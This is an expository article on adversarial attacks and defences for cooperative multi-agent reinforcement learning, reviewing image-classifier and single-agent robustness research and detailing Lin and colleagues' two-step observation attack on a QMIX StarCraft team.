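# Adversarial robustness of cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, compared with single agents and image classifiers

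## Teams of learning agents and the ways to attack them

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error to choose actions that earn a numerical reward. In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning (cooperative MARL), several agents learn at once and receive the same reward for their joint performance. Researchers have considered it for robot swarms, self-driving cars, traffic lights and mobile-phone base stations, where many devices must coordinate and no device can observe the whole system.

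An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into an action. In most current work, the policy is a neural network. Small, deliberate changes to an input can often make a trained network give a wrong output. Image classifiers and single learned agents have this weakness, and so do teams, because each member runs the same kind of network. Researchers disagree about whether being part of a team makes agents more vulnerable.

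A team of learning agents may be easier or harder to attack than a single agent. A team of five has five sets of sensors to tamper with, and perhaps radio links as well. Its members have also learned to rely on each other, so one member's mistake may disrupt the rest. But if an attacker disables one member, four still work, whereas disabling a lone agent leaves none. Which effect is larger presumably depends on the task, particularly on whether the members can do each other's work. Some researchers doubt that the published comparisons between teams and single agents measure the effect of cooperation at all.

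### The standard model of a team

Most of this literature describes a team as a decentralised partially observable Markov decision process, or Dec-POMDP. "Markov" means that the next state of the world depends only on the present state and the present actions. Amato (2024), in *An Introduction to Centralized Training for Decentralized Execution*, defines the model as a tuple, which can be written

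$$\langle I, S, \{A_i\}, T, R, \{\Omega_i\}, O, H, \gamma \rangle$$

with these parts:

- $I$ is the set of $n$ agents, and $S$ the set of states the world can be in.
- $A_i$ is the set of actions open to agent $i$. One action from each agent makes up a joint action $\mathbf{a} = (a_1, \dots, a_n)$.
- $T(s, \mathbf{a}, s')$ is the probability that joint action $\mathbf{a}$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$.
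- $R(s, \mathbf{a})$ is the reward, one number for the whole team.
- $\Omega_i$ is the set of observations agent $i$ can receive, and $O$ gives the probability of each combination of observations after a joint action and the state it led to.
- $H$ is the number of steps in an episode, and $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards.

At each step all the agents act at the same moment, the world moves to a new state, each agent receives its own observation, and the team receives its one reward. No agent sees the state itself. It therefore helps an agent to remember its history $h_i$ of past observations and actions, and its policy $\pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$ gives the probability of each action after that history. The team's joint policy is just the product of the separate ones:

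$$\pi(\mathbf{a} \mid \mathbf{h}) = \prod_{i \in I} \pi_i(a_i \mid h_i)$$

The agents try to maximise the expected team reward, $\mathbb{E}\big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\big]$, and an attacker tries to lower it.

Two details of this definition matter for robustness. First, $R$ has no index $i$, so the agents share one reward and a mistake by one lowers the reward for all. Second, $\pi_i$ depends only on $h_i$. If an attacker falsifies what agent 3 observes, agent 2 cannot correct it because it has no access to agent 3's input. Agent 2 can at most detect, from its own later observations, that agent 3 is behaving oddly.

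### Training together and acting apart

Computing the best joint policy for a Dec-POMDP is NEXP-complete, which Amato describes as essentially doubly exponential, so in practice researchers train approximate solutions. They usually use centralised training with decentralised execution (CTDE). During training, typically in a simulator, the learning algorithm can use any information, including the full state, every agent's observations and the other agents' policies. After training, each agent acts only on its own history. Amato says that nobody has formally defined CTDE, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also treats it as a design principle that many algorithms share.

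QMIX is the algorithm that matters most here. Rashid, Samvelyan and colleagues (2020), in *Monotonic Value Function Factorisation for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, give each agent a network that outputs an action value $Q_i(h_i, a_i)$, a score for each action the agent could take after its history. A second network, the mixing network, combines the agents' scores into one number $Q_{tot}$, an estimate of the team's future reward. The combination has to be monotonic:

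$$\frac{\partial Q_{tot}}{\partial Q_i} \ge 0 \quad \text{for every agent } i$$

Raising one agent's score can then never lower the team's. If every agent picks the action with its own highest score, the joint action therefore also has the highest $Q_{tot}$, and the agents don't need to consult each other. QMIX enforces the condition by keeping the weights of the mixing network non-negative. Other small networks compute those weights from the full state, so training uses information that no agent has on its own. The agents don't need the mixing network after training.

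Monotonicity limits the kinds of coordination QMIX can represent, as Rashid and colleagues show with a game for two agents who each choose A or B. Suppose the team earns 8 if both choose B, 1 if they differ, and 0 if both choose A. Then B is the better choice for each agent whatever the other does, and QMIX can represent the game exactly. If the payoff for two As is raised from 0 to 2, each agent should match its partner's choice, and no monotonic mixture of separate scores fits the four payoffs. QMIX also cannot exactly represent any other task in which an agent's best action depends on what the others do at the same moment, so one should be a little careful about reading results on QMIX as results about cooperation in general.

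Two other CTDE methods, MAPPO and MADDPG, appear repeatedly in the attack literature. MAPPO adapts the popular single-agent method PPO (proximal policy optimisation) by adding a value estimate that uses central information during training. *The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative, Multi-Agent Games* (2021) tested it on four cooperative benchmarks. MADDPG suits continuous actions such as motor commands. It trains a separate critic for each agent, which is a network that estimates future reward from the global state and all agents' actions.

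### Two test environments

Much of the evidence comes from the strategy video game StarCraft II. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid and colleagues, 2019) introduced SMAC, a benchmark of 14 scenarios that contain only small battles. Each allied unit has its own learning agent, and the game's built-in scripted AI commands the enemy. Researchers still use SMAC, for example in *Conditional Diffusion Model for Multi-Agent Dynamic Task Decomposition* (2025).

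On the 2s3z map, two Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, and three Zealots, which fight at close quarters, face an identical team. An agent sees units within a radius of nine and can attack enemies within a radius of six. For each unit in view, it receives numbers for distance, relative position, health, shield and type. It receives nothing about units farther away, so it cannot tell a distant teammate from a dead one. It can move in one of four directions, attack a particular enemy, stop, or (once dead) do nothing.

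The default reward adds up the damage the team deals, 10 points for each kill and 200 for winning, then scales the total so that a perfect episode earns about 20. It subtracts nothing for the team's own losses. A team can therefore lose every battle and still earn a fair amount of reward, and its win rate can fall much more sharply than its reward.

The SMAC map 2s3z requires less cooperation than one might think. Samvelyan and colleagues report that QMIX won 99% of its battles there, and that agents which each learned independently won 75%. A hand-written rule, under which the whole team attacks the nearest enemy until it dies and then moves on to the next, won 90%, though it had the unfair advantage of ignoring the limits on what units can see. On the map 5m_vs_6m, where five Marines face six, the same rule never won, while QMIX won 70%. According to *SMACv2* (2022), SMAC's units have no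 explicit way to communicate during testing. Researchers who want to study forged messages therefore need a different benchmark.

MuJoCo is a physics simulator in which a single agent ordinarily controls all the joints of a simulated robot. Multi-Agent MuJoCo, described in *FACMAC* (Peng, Rashid and colleagues, 2020), divides that control among several agents. It treats the robot's body as a graph, with joints as nodes and body segments as links, and assigns each agent one piece of the graph. In the two-agent version of HalfCheetah, a flat running figure, each agent controls three joints by choosing a number between −1 and 1 for each. Another version divides the same body among six agents. A setting $k$ determines how many joints beyond its own piece an agent can observe.

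The divided robot has the same goal as the undivided one, and the single-agent reward becomes the team reward. This makes the environment unusually useful for comparing a team with a single agent, because a researcher can train one controller on the whole body and several on its parts, then attack both. When $k$ is small, however, the agents also have less information than the single controller, so the two setups differ in more than the number of agents.

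### What an attacker is trying to do

The formal notion of an attack comes from image classification. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (2013) introduced the term "adversarial example", and Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, describe the changes involved as "small but intentionally worst-case perturbations". Let $f$ be a classifier that labels an input $x$ correctly. An adversarial example for $x$ is an input $\tilde{x}$ such that

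$$\|\tilde{x} - x\| \le \varepsilon \quad \text{and} \quad f(\tilde{x}) \ne f(x)$$

The norm $\|\cdot\|$ measures the size of the change, for instance as the largest change to any one pixel or the sum of all the changes, and $\varepsilon$ is the perturbation budget. *DeepFool* (2015) instead searches for the smallest change that alters the label. The larger that change, the more robust the classifier is at $x$.

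For an agent, $x$ becomes an observation and the label becomes an action. A wrong action is not yet a success for the attacker, however. If a Stalker shoots the Zealot on the left when it meant to shoot the one on the right, the battle may go just as well. The attacker's real target is the team reward over the whole episode. Write $C$ for the set of agents whose observations the attacker can reach. An observation attack then looks for false observations $\tilde{o}$ that solve

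$$\min_{\tilde{o}} \; \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t R(s_t, \mathbf{a}_t)\Big] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \|\tilde{o}_{i,t} - o_{i,t}\| \le \varepsilon \ \text{ for each } i \in C$$

while agents outside $C$ see what they would normally see. The attack leaves the true state alone and reaches it only through the actions that the deceived agents take. Compared with the image case the attacker has two extra decisions to make, which agents to deceive and at which moments. The budget also means something a little different. For a photograph, a small $\varepsilon$ keeps the change invisible to a person, but no person looks at a StarCraft unit's list of distances and health points, and there the limit is more of a convention.

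A complete threat model states what the attacker knows, what the attacker can change, and by how much. An attack is white-box if the attacker has the parameters of the victim's network, and black-box otherwise. To speed up learning, Samvelyan and colleagues use one set of network parameters for all the agents and tell the agents apart by an identity number in the input. An attacker who copies the network from one of these agents therefore has white-box access to all of them.

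### The ways in

Standen, Kim and Szabo (2023) reviewed 57 papers, selected from 350, and classified attacks by the route the attacker takes. Their survey, *SoK*, was later published in ACM Computing Surveys as *Adversarial Machine Learning Attacks and Defences in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025). All five of their routes concern agents that have finished training. The last row of the table adds the training phase, which they deliberately left out.

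| Way in | What the attacker changes | What the attacker needs | Term in the survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observations | What an agent sees | Access to its sensors, or to objects in its view | Observation perturbation |
| Actions | What an agent does, whatever its policy chose | Control of the agent or its motors | Action perturbation |
| Messages in transit | What one agent tells another | A position on the network between them | Communication perturbation |
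| Forged messages | Nothing existing; the attacker adds new messages | Permission or ability to send | Malicious communications |
| Ordinary moves | The situation the agents find themselves in | A body in the same environment, for example as an opponent | Natural adversarial examples |
| Training | Rewards or recorded experience | Access to the training process | (outside its scope) |

The categories overlap, as the survey acknowledges. A message is a kind of action for its sender and often part of the observation for its receiver. Observation and action attacks are also related, because an attacker who deceives one agent can harm the team only through that agent's actions. Full control of those actions can therefore do at least as much harm as any deception of the same agent. Researchers who study teams usually call an agent compromised when the attacker has such control. The attacker may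 also train an adversarial policy, a learned way of acting that uses ordinary moves to make other agents fail, and run it on the compromised agent or on an opponent.

Messages between agents are the one route of attack that a single agent doesn't have. Standen and colleagues note that people often cannot read the messages that learned agents exchange. An attacker who doesn't need to fool a human reader might replace a whole message instead of keeping changes within a perturbation budget. Xue, Qiu and colleagues (2022) trained a model to generate harmful messages and found many leading communication methods vulnerable to it. Careful targeting can also help the attacker. *Finding the Weakest Link* (Standen, Kim and Szabo, 2026) presents ways to choose the victim, the message and the timing, along with new attack objectives. These made the attack more effective in half of the thirty scenarios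 tested.

Attacks on training go by the name of poisoning. In the OECD's summary, NIST's *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025), a taxonomy from the US standards agency, puts poisoning beside evasion (deceiving a finished model) and privacy attacks as the main classes for predictive systems. The mathematics of QMIX shows why a shared reward might matter here. Training pushes $Q_{tot}$ towards a target of the form

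$$y = r + \gamma \max_{\mathbf{a}'} Q_{tot}(\mathbf{h}', \mathbf{a}', s')$$

where $r$ is the team reward just received and the primes mark the next step. The correction then flows back through the mixing network into every agent's own network. One falsified value of $r$ can thus distort what all the agents learn, whereas a falsified observation after training directly misleads only the agent that receives it.

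A plain Dec-POMDP cannot represent any of these attackers, because all its agents share the same reward. Standen and colleagues therefore give each agent its own reward function, so that an agent can be an adversary, and add a function that alters an agent's observation before the agent receives it. Separate parameters set how large the alteration may be, which parts of the observation it affects, and when it happens. Their survey also found few attacks on teams to classify, compared with many on single agents.

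### Three senses of "more exposed"

Saying that teams are more exposed than single agents can mean that they offer an attacker more ways in, that they suffer more damage for a given effort, or that they are harder to defend. A team whose members exchange messages has more ways in than a lone agent because its messages can be forged, whether or not a forgery lowers the team's reward. The first attack on a StarCraft team supports the claim about damage. In *On the Robustness of Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Lin, Dzeparoska and colleagues (2020) altered what a single agent saw, and the whole team lost. The difficulty of defence is illustrated by *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, in which Li, Mao and colleagues (2025) found over some 82,620 experiments that a team able to withstand noise in all its members' actions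 may still fail when one member's observations are noisy.

A team may have a message channel that its members barely use, which gives an attacker another way in but allows almost no extra damage. It is also hard to define "the same effort" for different attacks. Li and colleagues allowed a perturbation of 0.1 per agent when they disturbed every agent and 0.2 when they disturbed only one. In a team of five, the attack on every agent adds up to 0.5, two and a half times as much as the attack on one, although each victim suffers half as large a change. Whether that is a fair comparison depends on whether a real attacker would find it harder to break into another device or to make a bigger change on a device already under control.

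## What is known about image classifiers and single agents

Researchers first developed most attacks on learning agents, alone or in teams, for use against image classifiers. For image classifiers, researchers also have a fairly settled way of measuring robustness, which they reached after years of work and many failed defences.

### How small changes fool a classifier

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy and colleagues searched for the smallest change to an image that would make a network give a chosen wrong label. They succeeded on every network they studied, with changes that were hard to see. Random noise was much less effective. A network still classified about half of the handwritten digits correctly when they added so much noise that people could hardly read the digits. Adversarial changes less than a tenth as large as this noise reduced accuracy to zero.

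Some of the altered digits also fooled other networks, even ones trained on entirely different images. The rate ranged from 2% to 87% across the pairs of networks tested. This transfer makes black-box attacks possible, because an attacker can train a substitute network, alter images to fool it, and hope they also fool the target.

Goodfellow and colleagues offered an explanation of adversarial examples that needs only a linear classifier. For example, suppose a classifier computes the score $2x_1 - 3x_2 + x_3$ and outputs "cat" when the score is positive. The input (0.5, 0.2, 0.1) scores 0.5, so the output is "cat". An attacker who can change each number by at most 0.1 lowers the two inputs with positive weights and raises the one with a negative weight. This gives (0.4, 0.3, 0), which scores 0.8 − 0.9 + 0 = −0.1, so the output is no longer "cat".

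The three changes moved the score by 0.1 × (2 + 3 + 1) = 0.6. In general the shift is $\varepsilon m n$, where $\varepsilon$ is the size of the change to each input, $m$ is the average size of the weights, and $n$ is the number of inputs. A 32 by 32 pixel colour picture has about 3,000 inputs. With the same average weight of 2, changing each input by 0.0001 is enough to move the score by 0.6. Random changes of that size mostly cancel out, and typically move the score by only about 0.01.

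A neural network isn't linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that it is close enough for the same trick to work. Their fast gradient sign method computes

$$\tilde{x} = x + \varepsilon \, \mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x J(\theta, x, y)\big)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the network's parameters, $y$ is the correct label, and the loss $J$ measures how wrong the network's answer is. The gradient gives the direction in which to move each pixel to increase the loss, and the attacker moves every pixel by the full $\varepsilon$ in that direction. One gradient calculation is all it takes. On a linear classifier the method finds the worst possible change exactly. A classifier that told handwritten 3s from 7s with an error of 1.6% got 99% wrong after the attack, with pixels on a scale from 0 to 1 and $\varepsilon = 0.25$.

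### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to train on the attacks. Goodfellow and colleagues gave clean digits and freshly attacked ones equal weight in the loss, which cut the error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise of the same size left the error at 86% or higher.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, turned the idea into a precise optimisation problem:

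$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)} \Big[ \max_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} L(\theta, x + \delta, y) \Big]$$

The attacker looks for the change $\delta$ that raises the loss $L$ the most (the inner maximum), while the defender looks for parameters that keep even this worst loss low (the outer minimum). If the defender succeeds, no attack within the budget, whatever algorithm produced it, can cause a high loss. However, nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a large network.

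Mądry and colleagues approximated the worst change within the budget using projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD starts at a random point within the budget, takes a small step in the direction of the gradient's sign, moves back to the nearest allowed point if the step exceeded the budget, and repeats. To check whether PGD was missing much worse changes, they restarted it 100,000 times on each of several images. The final losses clustered tightly. They conjectured that no other gradient-based attack would do significantly better, which is unproven but has held up well.

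They tested the defence on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, letting the attacker change each colour value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255. The defended network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly and 45.8% under a 20-step PGD attack. A network of the same design with ordinary training reached 95.2% on clean images. Robustness also required larger networks. Small networks trained against PGD gave every image the same label.

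### Defences that failed, and a standard test

Many other defences seemed to do better until researchers attacked them properly. A white-box attacker normally follows the network's gradient, so a defence can look strong by making the gradient useless. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences from one leading conference and found that seven relied on this effect. Some of the seven included steps that have no gradient, while others added randomness or ran so many stages of computation that the gradient vanished or exploded.

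When a defence included a step with no gradient, Athalye and colleagues used a smooth approximation of that step to compute the gradient. When a defence was random, they averaged over many draws. They broke six of the seven defences completely and one partly. The adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, also among the nine, kept 47% accuracy under attack.

By 2020 nearly all new defences came with tests against adaptive attacks, meaning attacks designed for that particular defence. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) substantially reduced the accuracy of all thirteen published defences it examined. One of them, k-Winners-Take-All, kept only the largest values in each layer and set the rest to zero. Tiny changes to the input then made the loss jump, so the gradient at any single point was a poor guide to the loss nearby. Tramèr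 and colleagues instead followed the average gradient over 20,000 random points near the image, which reduced accuracy from a claimed 50.0% to 0.16%. The network had also undergone adversarial training, so adding k-Winners-Take-All had made it less robust than adversarial training alone.

Another of the thirteen defenses was designed to detect attacks rather than resist them. It flagged images for which the network's output changed unusually when noise was added, and its developers reported that it caught 71.4% of attacks. The adaptive attack altered images so that the network's output resembled its output for an ordinary image of another class, and the detector caught none of them.

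Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, nevertheless built an automatic test, AutoAttack, which they presented as a minimum. It runs four attacks and needs no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that shorten their steps when progress stalls. One of these uses a loss that doesn't depend on the scale of the network's scores, because ordinary PGD can fail when very large scores make the computer round the gradient to zero. The third is a different gradient-based attack, and the fourth uses no gradients, which helps when a defence has hidden them. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 models from 35 papers. For 13 models it lowered the robust accuracy, the share of images still classified correctly under attack, by more than 10%.

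The public leaderboard *RobustBench* is based on AutoAttack and also fixes the dataset and perturbation budget. It excludes defences that use randomness or run an optimisation loop, since such defences often make gradient-based attacks harder without making the model more robust. It also accepts stronger adaptive attacks from outsiders. A stronger attack can still lower a model's score, so the score is an upper limit on the model's true robustness.

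*VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared all 186 defended models in the leaderboard's four main tracks with ordinary classifiers. The table gives the most robust model on three datasets. CIFAR-100 resembles CIFAR-10 but has 100 classes, and ImageNet contains larger photographs in 1,000 classes.

| Dataset | Largest change per colour value | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under AutoAttack | Best ordinary classifier, clean |
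|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 93.6% | 75.28% | 99.50% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 | 75.13% | 44.78% | 96.08% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 78.80% | 62.12% | 91.00% |

All three leading models use *MeanSparse* (2024), which modifies a network's activation functions after training. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) ranks a different model first on CIFAR-10, so the exact order at the top varies by source. The ImageNet budget is half the CIFAR budget, which makes the two robust accuracies hard to compare. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. Progress may be slow, or researchers may just have stopped submitting models.

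*Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) reports a higher figure for CIFAR-10, 76.63%, for a randomised defence tested with a version of AutoAttack made for randomised models. RobustBench would not accept this defence, and ranking it above the leaders would be premature given what happened to earlier randomised defences.

Robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 has risen from about 46% to 75% since 2017, but an attacker can still make the best model fail on a quarter of the images. Defended models are also less accurate on clean images. Bunzel found that they scored an average of 7.6 percentage points lower on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 lower on ImageNet than ordinary classifiers of the same or a similar design.

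### What a sequence of decisions adds

An agent makes hundreds of decisions in a row, and many wrong ones cost it nothing. In the video game Pong, a player who moves the paddle the wrong way while the ball is travelling towards the opponent usually has time to recover. The same mistake just before the ball arrives loses the point. If $Q(s, a)$ is the future reward the agent can expect after taking action $a$ in state $s$, the most that one forced mistake can cost is

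$$\Delta(s) = \max_a Q(s,a) - \min_a Q(s,a)$$

An attacker with few chances should save them for states where $\Delta(s)$ is large.

In one of the earliest attacks on reinforcement learning agents, *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies* (Huang, Papernot and colleagues, 2017) applied the fast gradient sign method to the screen images that Atari-playing agents received. Scores fell for agents trained with several different algorithms. The method treats the agent as a classifier whose correct label is the action it would have chosen, and alters the image at every step to push the agent away from that action, whether or not the action matters.

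Yen-Chen Lin and colleagues (2017), in *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, attacked only when the agent strongly preferred one action to the others. This did as much damage as attacking at every step, with about a quarter as many attacks. They could also lead an agent to a chosen state by planning a series of false images, with a success rate above 70%.

Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, gave the problem its standard mathematical form, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It starts from a Dec-POMDP with only one agent, which sees the state $s$ directly. It then adds a set $B(s)$ of false states that the attacker may show in place of $s$, and an attacker $\nu$ that picks one of them, $\nu(s) \in B(s)$. The expected future reward is then

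$$V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s) = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \nu(s)) \sum_{s'} T(s,a,s') \big[ R(s,a) + \gamma V_{\pi \circ \nu}(s') \big]$$

The equation uses the true state everywhere except in the policy $\pi$, which receives the false state, because the attack affects only the sensors.

If the agent's policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement learning problem of its own. Its "actions" are the false states $\tilde{s}$, its reward is the agent's reward with the sign reversed, and its transition probabilities are

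$$\tilde{T}(s, \tilde{s}, s') = \sum_a \pi(a \mid \tilde{s}) \, T(s, a, s')$$

The best attacker can thus plan ahead, letting the agent do well for a few steps if that leads to a fall later. An attack on one decision at a time would never do this. It is harder to determine whether the agent always has a best reply to such an attacker, a question that also matters for teams.

Zhang and colleagues proved that the reward an attacker can take away is limited by how far the agent's action probabilities can change within $B(s)$. As a defence, they added a penalty on such changes to several training algorithms. An attacker has little influence over an agent that acts almost the same on all the false states it might see, but such an agent may also miss real differences between nearby states.

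In *Robust Reinforcement Learning on State Observations with Learned Optimal Adversary* (2021), largely the same group used reinforcement learning to train the attacker. On HalfCheetah, an agent trained with PPO earned about 7,100 points undisturbed and fell below zero against the learned attacker. The group then trained agent and attacker in alternation, using the earlier penalty and a network that remembers past observations. The resulting agent earned about 6,200 points undisturbed and 4,800 under attack. As with images, the defence somewhat reduced performance without an attack, but here it prevented most of the loss that the attack had caused.

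### Attacks through ordinary play

An attacker may be able to make an agent fail by controlling its opponent, without touching the agent's sensors. In *Adversarial Policies*, Gleave, Dennis and colleagues (2019) studied contests between two simulated robots, including one where a runner tries to cross a line and a blocker tries to stop it. The blocker that came with the game won 47% of the time. Gleave and colleagues trained a new blocker against the fixed runner, using less than 3% of the steps that had gone into training the runner, and it won 86% of the time. The new blocker never stood up; it lay on the ground in odd positions, and the runner fell over.

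The blocker seems to have won by influencing what the runner saw rather than by physically obstructing it. When Gleave and colleagues hid the blocker's position from the runner, the runner did much better against the blocker but worse against a normal opponent. Retraining the runner against the new blocker helped against that blocker, but they could often train another that beat the retrained runner. New attacks had similarly beaten image classifier defences that were tested only against known attacks.

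*SUB-PLAY* (Ma, Dai and colleagues, 2024) attributes such weaknesses to self-play, in which a program learns by playing against copies of itself. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, a policy is safe from exploitation only if it is part of an equilibrium, and self-play doesn't guarantee one in a finite amount of training. Even a policy that is strong against normal opponents can be exploited. The paper cites attacks on Go programs that play better than human champions, in which the adversarial policy won more than 77% of its games, although the same policy loses to amateurs.

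### Single-agent defences in 2025 and 2026

Recent work has moved beyond small changes to every observation. Nie, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning via Optimal Adversary Aware Policy Optimization*, consider an attacker who alters the agent's actions, for example by adding a small error to each motor command. Training against a learned attacker takes extra experience, so they build the worst case into the agent's own value estimate:

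$$Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \, \mathbb{E}_{s'} \Big[ \min_{\|\delta\| \le \varepsilon} \mathbb{E}_{a' \sim \pi} \, Q_{\mathrm{adv}}(s', a' + \delta) \Big]$$

An ordinary estimate assumes that the agent's next action $a'$ will be carried out as intended. This one assumes the most harmful allowed error $\delta$ at the next step and, through $Q_{\mathrm{adv}}$, at every later step. Nie and colleagues prove that repeating this update converges to the best policy against such an attacker. In practice, they train one estimate for normal conditions and another for the worst case, and improve the policy on a weighted mix of both.

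The reported experiments on continuous control tasks show better resistance to several kinds of action attack, with ordinary performance maintained. The proof covers only exact updates. With neural networks, PGD only approximates the worst $\delta$, so a poor search could again make a policy look safer than it is.

Stahlhofen, Hermes and colleagues (2026), in *ADMISSABLE*, question the usual perturbation budget. They doubt that someone attacking a robot would change all its sensor readings slightly, because disabling the one or two that matter most may be easier. Their attacker removes one reading for a whole episode. Every 5,000 training steps, they measure how well the agent copes without each reading, and then more often remove the readings whose loss hurts performance most.

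Experiments on three simulated robots, with 11, 17 and 105 readings, compared targeted training with removing readings at random during training. Targeted training gave better worst-case performance on all three robots, and its advantage grew with the number of readings. On the largest robot, the agent trained with random removal did well on average across possible failures but still failed badly when it lost its most important reading. The experiments tested only one missing reading at a time.

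The two defences address different attacks, and we can infer little about one from the result for the other. This is fairly typical of work on agents, where a paper's choice of task and attack can matter as much as its defence. How well such methods work in teams is a separate question.

### What a comparison with teams must hold equal

Showing that teams are more fragile than single agents or image classifiers requires comparable attacks on each, because the attacker's knowledge alone can change the result. Mądry and colleagues attacked a defended CIFAR-10 network with seven steps of PGD, using the same perturbation budget each time. The network's accuracy was 50.0% when the attacks were made with access to the network itself, 64.2% when they were made on an independently trained copy, and 86.0% on an undefended copy. If a researcher attacks a team with full access to its parameters but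 attacks a single agent through a substitute model, a difference of this size may have nothing to do with cooperation.

Besides having equal access, the attack has to suit its target. A learned attacker that must deceive five agents has more to learn than one that deceives a single agent, so with the same amount of training it may end up further from the worst case. The team would then look robust because the attack was weak, as many image defences did.

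Giving attackers the same budget $\varepsilon$ for each input doesn't give them equal power, since in the linear case the total effect grows with the number of inputs. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 inputs, while the mid-sized robot in Stahlhofen's experiments has 17. Multi-Agent MuJoCo allows a fairer comparison, but two agents may observe the same joint, and an attacker can then give each a different false reading of it. A single controller receives only one reading. The researcher has to decide whether to allow contradictory readings, which are arguably a real weakness of teams, or to forbid them so that teams and single controllers face the same attack.

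Finally, the undefended policies should perform about equally well before the attack. On the StarCraft map 2s3z, for example, QMIX wins 99% of games and independent agents win 75%. If an attack reduced both to 50%, QMIX would lose 49 percentage points and the independent agents 25, even though they would perform equally well under attack. A researcher can avoid this problem by stopping the stronger policy's training early, so that both have similar win rates before the attack. Otherwise, the paper should report each policy's performance before and after the attack, as the image leaderboards do, and not only the drop.

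## The case that cooperation makes teams more fragile

Lin and colleagues, who made the first attack on a StarCraft team, proposed the hypothesis behind this position. They suspected that learning to cooperate, though it makes agents perform better as a team than learning alone does, also makes the team more vulnerable when one member fails.

A simple game that Rashid and colleagues used to illustrate QMIX shows how cooperation could make a team more fragile. The team earns 8 points if both agents choose B but only 1 if they differ, so an attacker who forces one agent to choose A cuts the reward to 1, even though the other agent still makes the right choice. If each choice of B instead added 4 points, two Bs would still earn 8, but the same attack would leave the team with 4. The team loses more in the first game because choosing B is worth more to the team when the other agent also chooses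 B.

*Interaction-Breaking Adversarial Learning Framework for Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Kang and colleagues, 2026) traces the fragility to training instead. When coordination partly fails, agents face situations that they rarely met while learning, and they may respond badly. This explanation leaves more room for a defence, because developers can add such failures to the training. Lee and colleagues do this by hiding groups of agents from each other and disturbing their actions. No training helps in the first game above, because once the attacker controls one agent, the other cannot earn the team more than 1 point.

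### Why a plain image attack was not enough

Lin and colleagues wanted to lower a QMIX team's reward by changing one agent's observations. They found three obstacles to using an attack from image classification unchanged.

An attacker would like to follow the gradient of the team's reward downwards, but QMIX learns $Q_{tot}$, its estimate of that reward, on the assumption that every agent takes its best action. The estimate is therefore unreliable for the bad actions an attacker looks for. Computing it also involves picking the largest of several action values, which is not differentiable.

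A wrong action also does not necessarily hurt the team. The team won 28.7% of its games when the victim was attacked with the fast gradient sign method, more than when the victim acted at random.

The last obstacle is the small number of inputs. The victim's observation had only 96 numbers, 1/32 as many as a CIFAR-10 image, so small changes have less chance to add up. The inputs were also hard to exploit. For example, raising the victim's apparent health raised its estimated value for every action, presumably because a healthy unit can expect more reward whatever it does. This does little to change which action looks best.

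### The two-step attack

Lin and colleagues first worked out which action by the victim would hurt the team most, then looked for a false observation that would make the victim take it.

In the first step, they kept the policies of the other four agents fixed. This left a single-agent learning problem of finding the victim policy that lowers the team reward most. They solved it with a deep Q-network, a standard method that learns the value of each action by trial and error. The attacker doesn't need the gradient of the team's reward, because it can play many games and observe the reward. It doesn't need the victim's parameters for this step either.

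The second step does use the victim's parameters. Lin and colleagues adapted an image attack called JSMA, which scores each input by how much it favors the target action over the others. They scored inputs in pairs because two inputs that are not much use alone can work together. Suppose raising input 1 adds 3 to the target action's value and 4 to the total value of the other actions, while raising input 2 subtracts 1 from the target and 6 from the others. Each input alone moves the target and the others in the same direction, but raising both adds 2 to the target and subtracts 2 from the others. The attack repeatedly changes the best pair until the victim prefers the target action. It starts with small steps and uses larger ones if they fail.

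The two steps can work against each other, because the most harmful action may be one that the victim is very reluctant to take. Lin and colleagues therefore added a penalty to the loss used in the first step:

$$L = \sum \Big[ \big(y - Q_{\text{adv}}(o, a)\big)^2 + \lambda d^2 \Big]$$

Here $Q_{\text{adv}}$ is the attacker's estimate of how useful an action is, $y$ is the usual learning target for that estimate, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The gap $d$ is the difference between the value the victim assigns to its preferred action and the value it assigns to the action the attacker wants it to take. The regularised attacker is meant to choose actions that are easier to induce, and to use difficult ones only when they would harm the team a lot.

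The team played on the map 2s3z, and the victim was one of its two Stalkers. The attack reduced the average team reward from 20 to 9.4 and the win rate from 98.9% (99.8% in one of the paper's tables) to 0%. False observations alone lowered the reward by 10.62 points, almost as much as the 10.65 points lost when the attacker controlled the Stalker directly.

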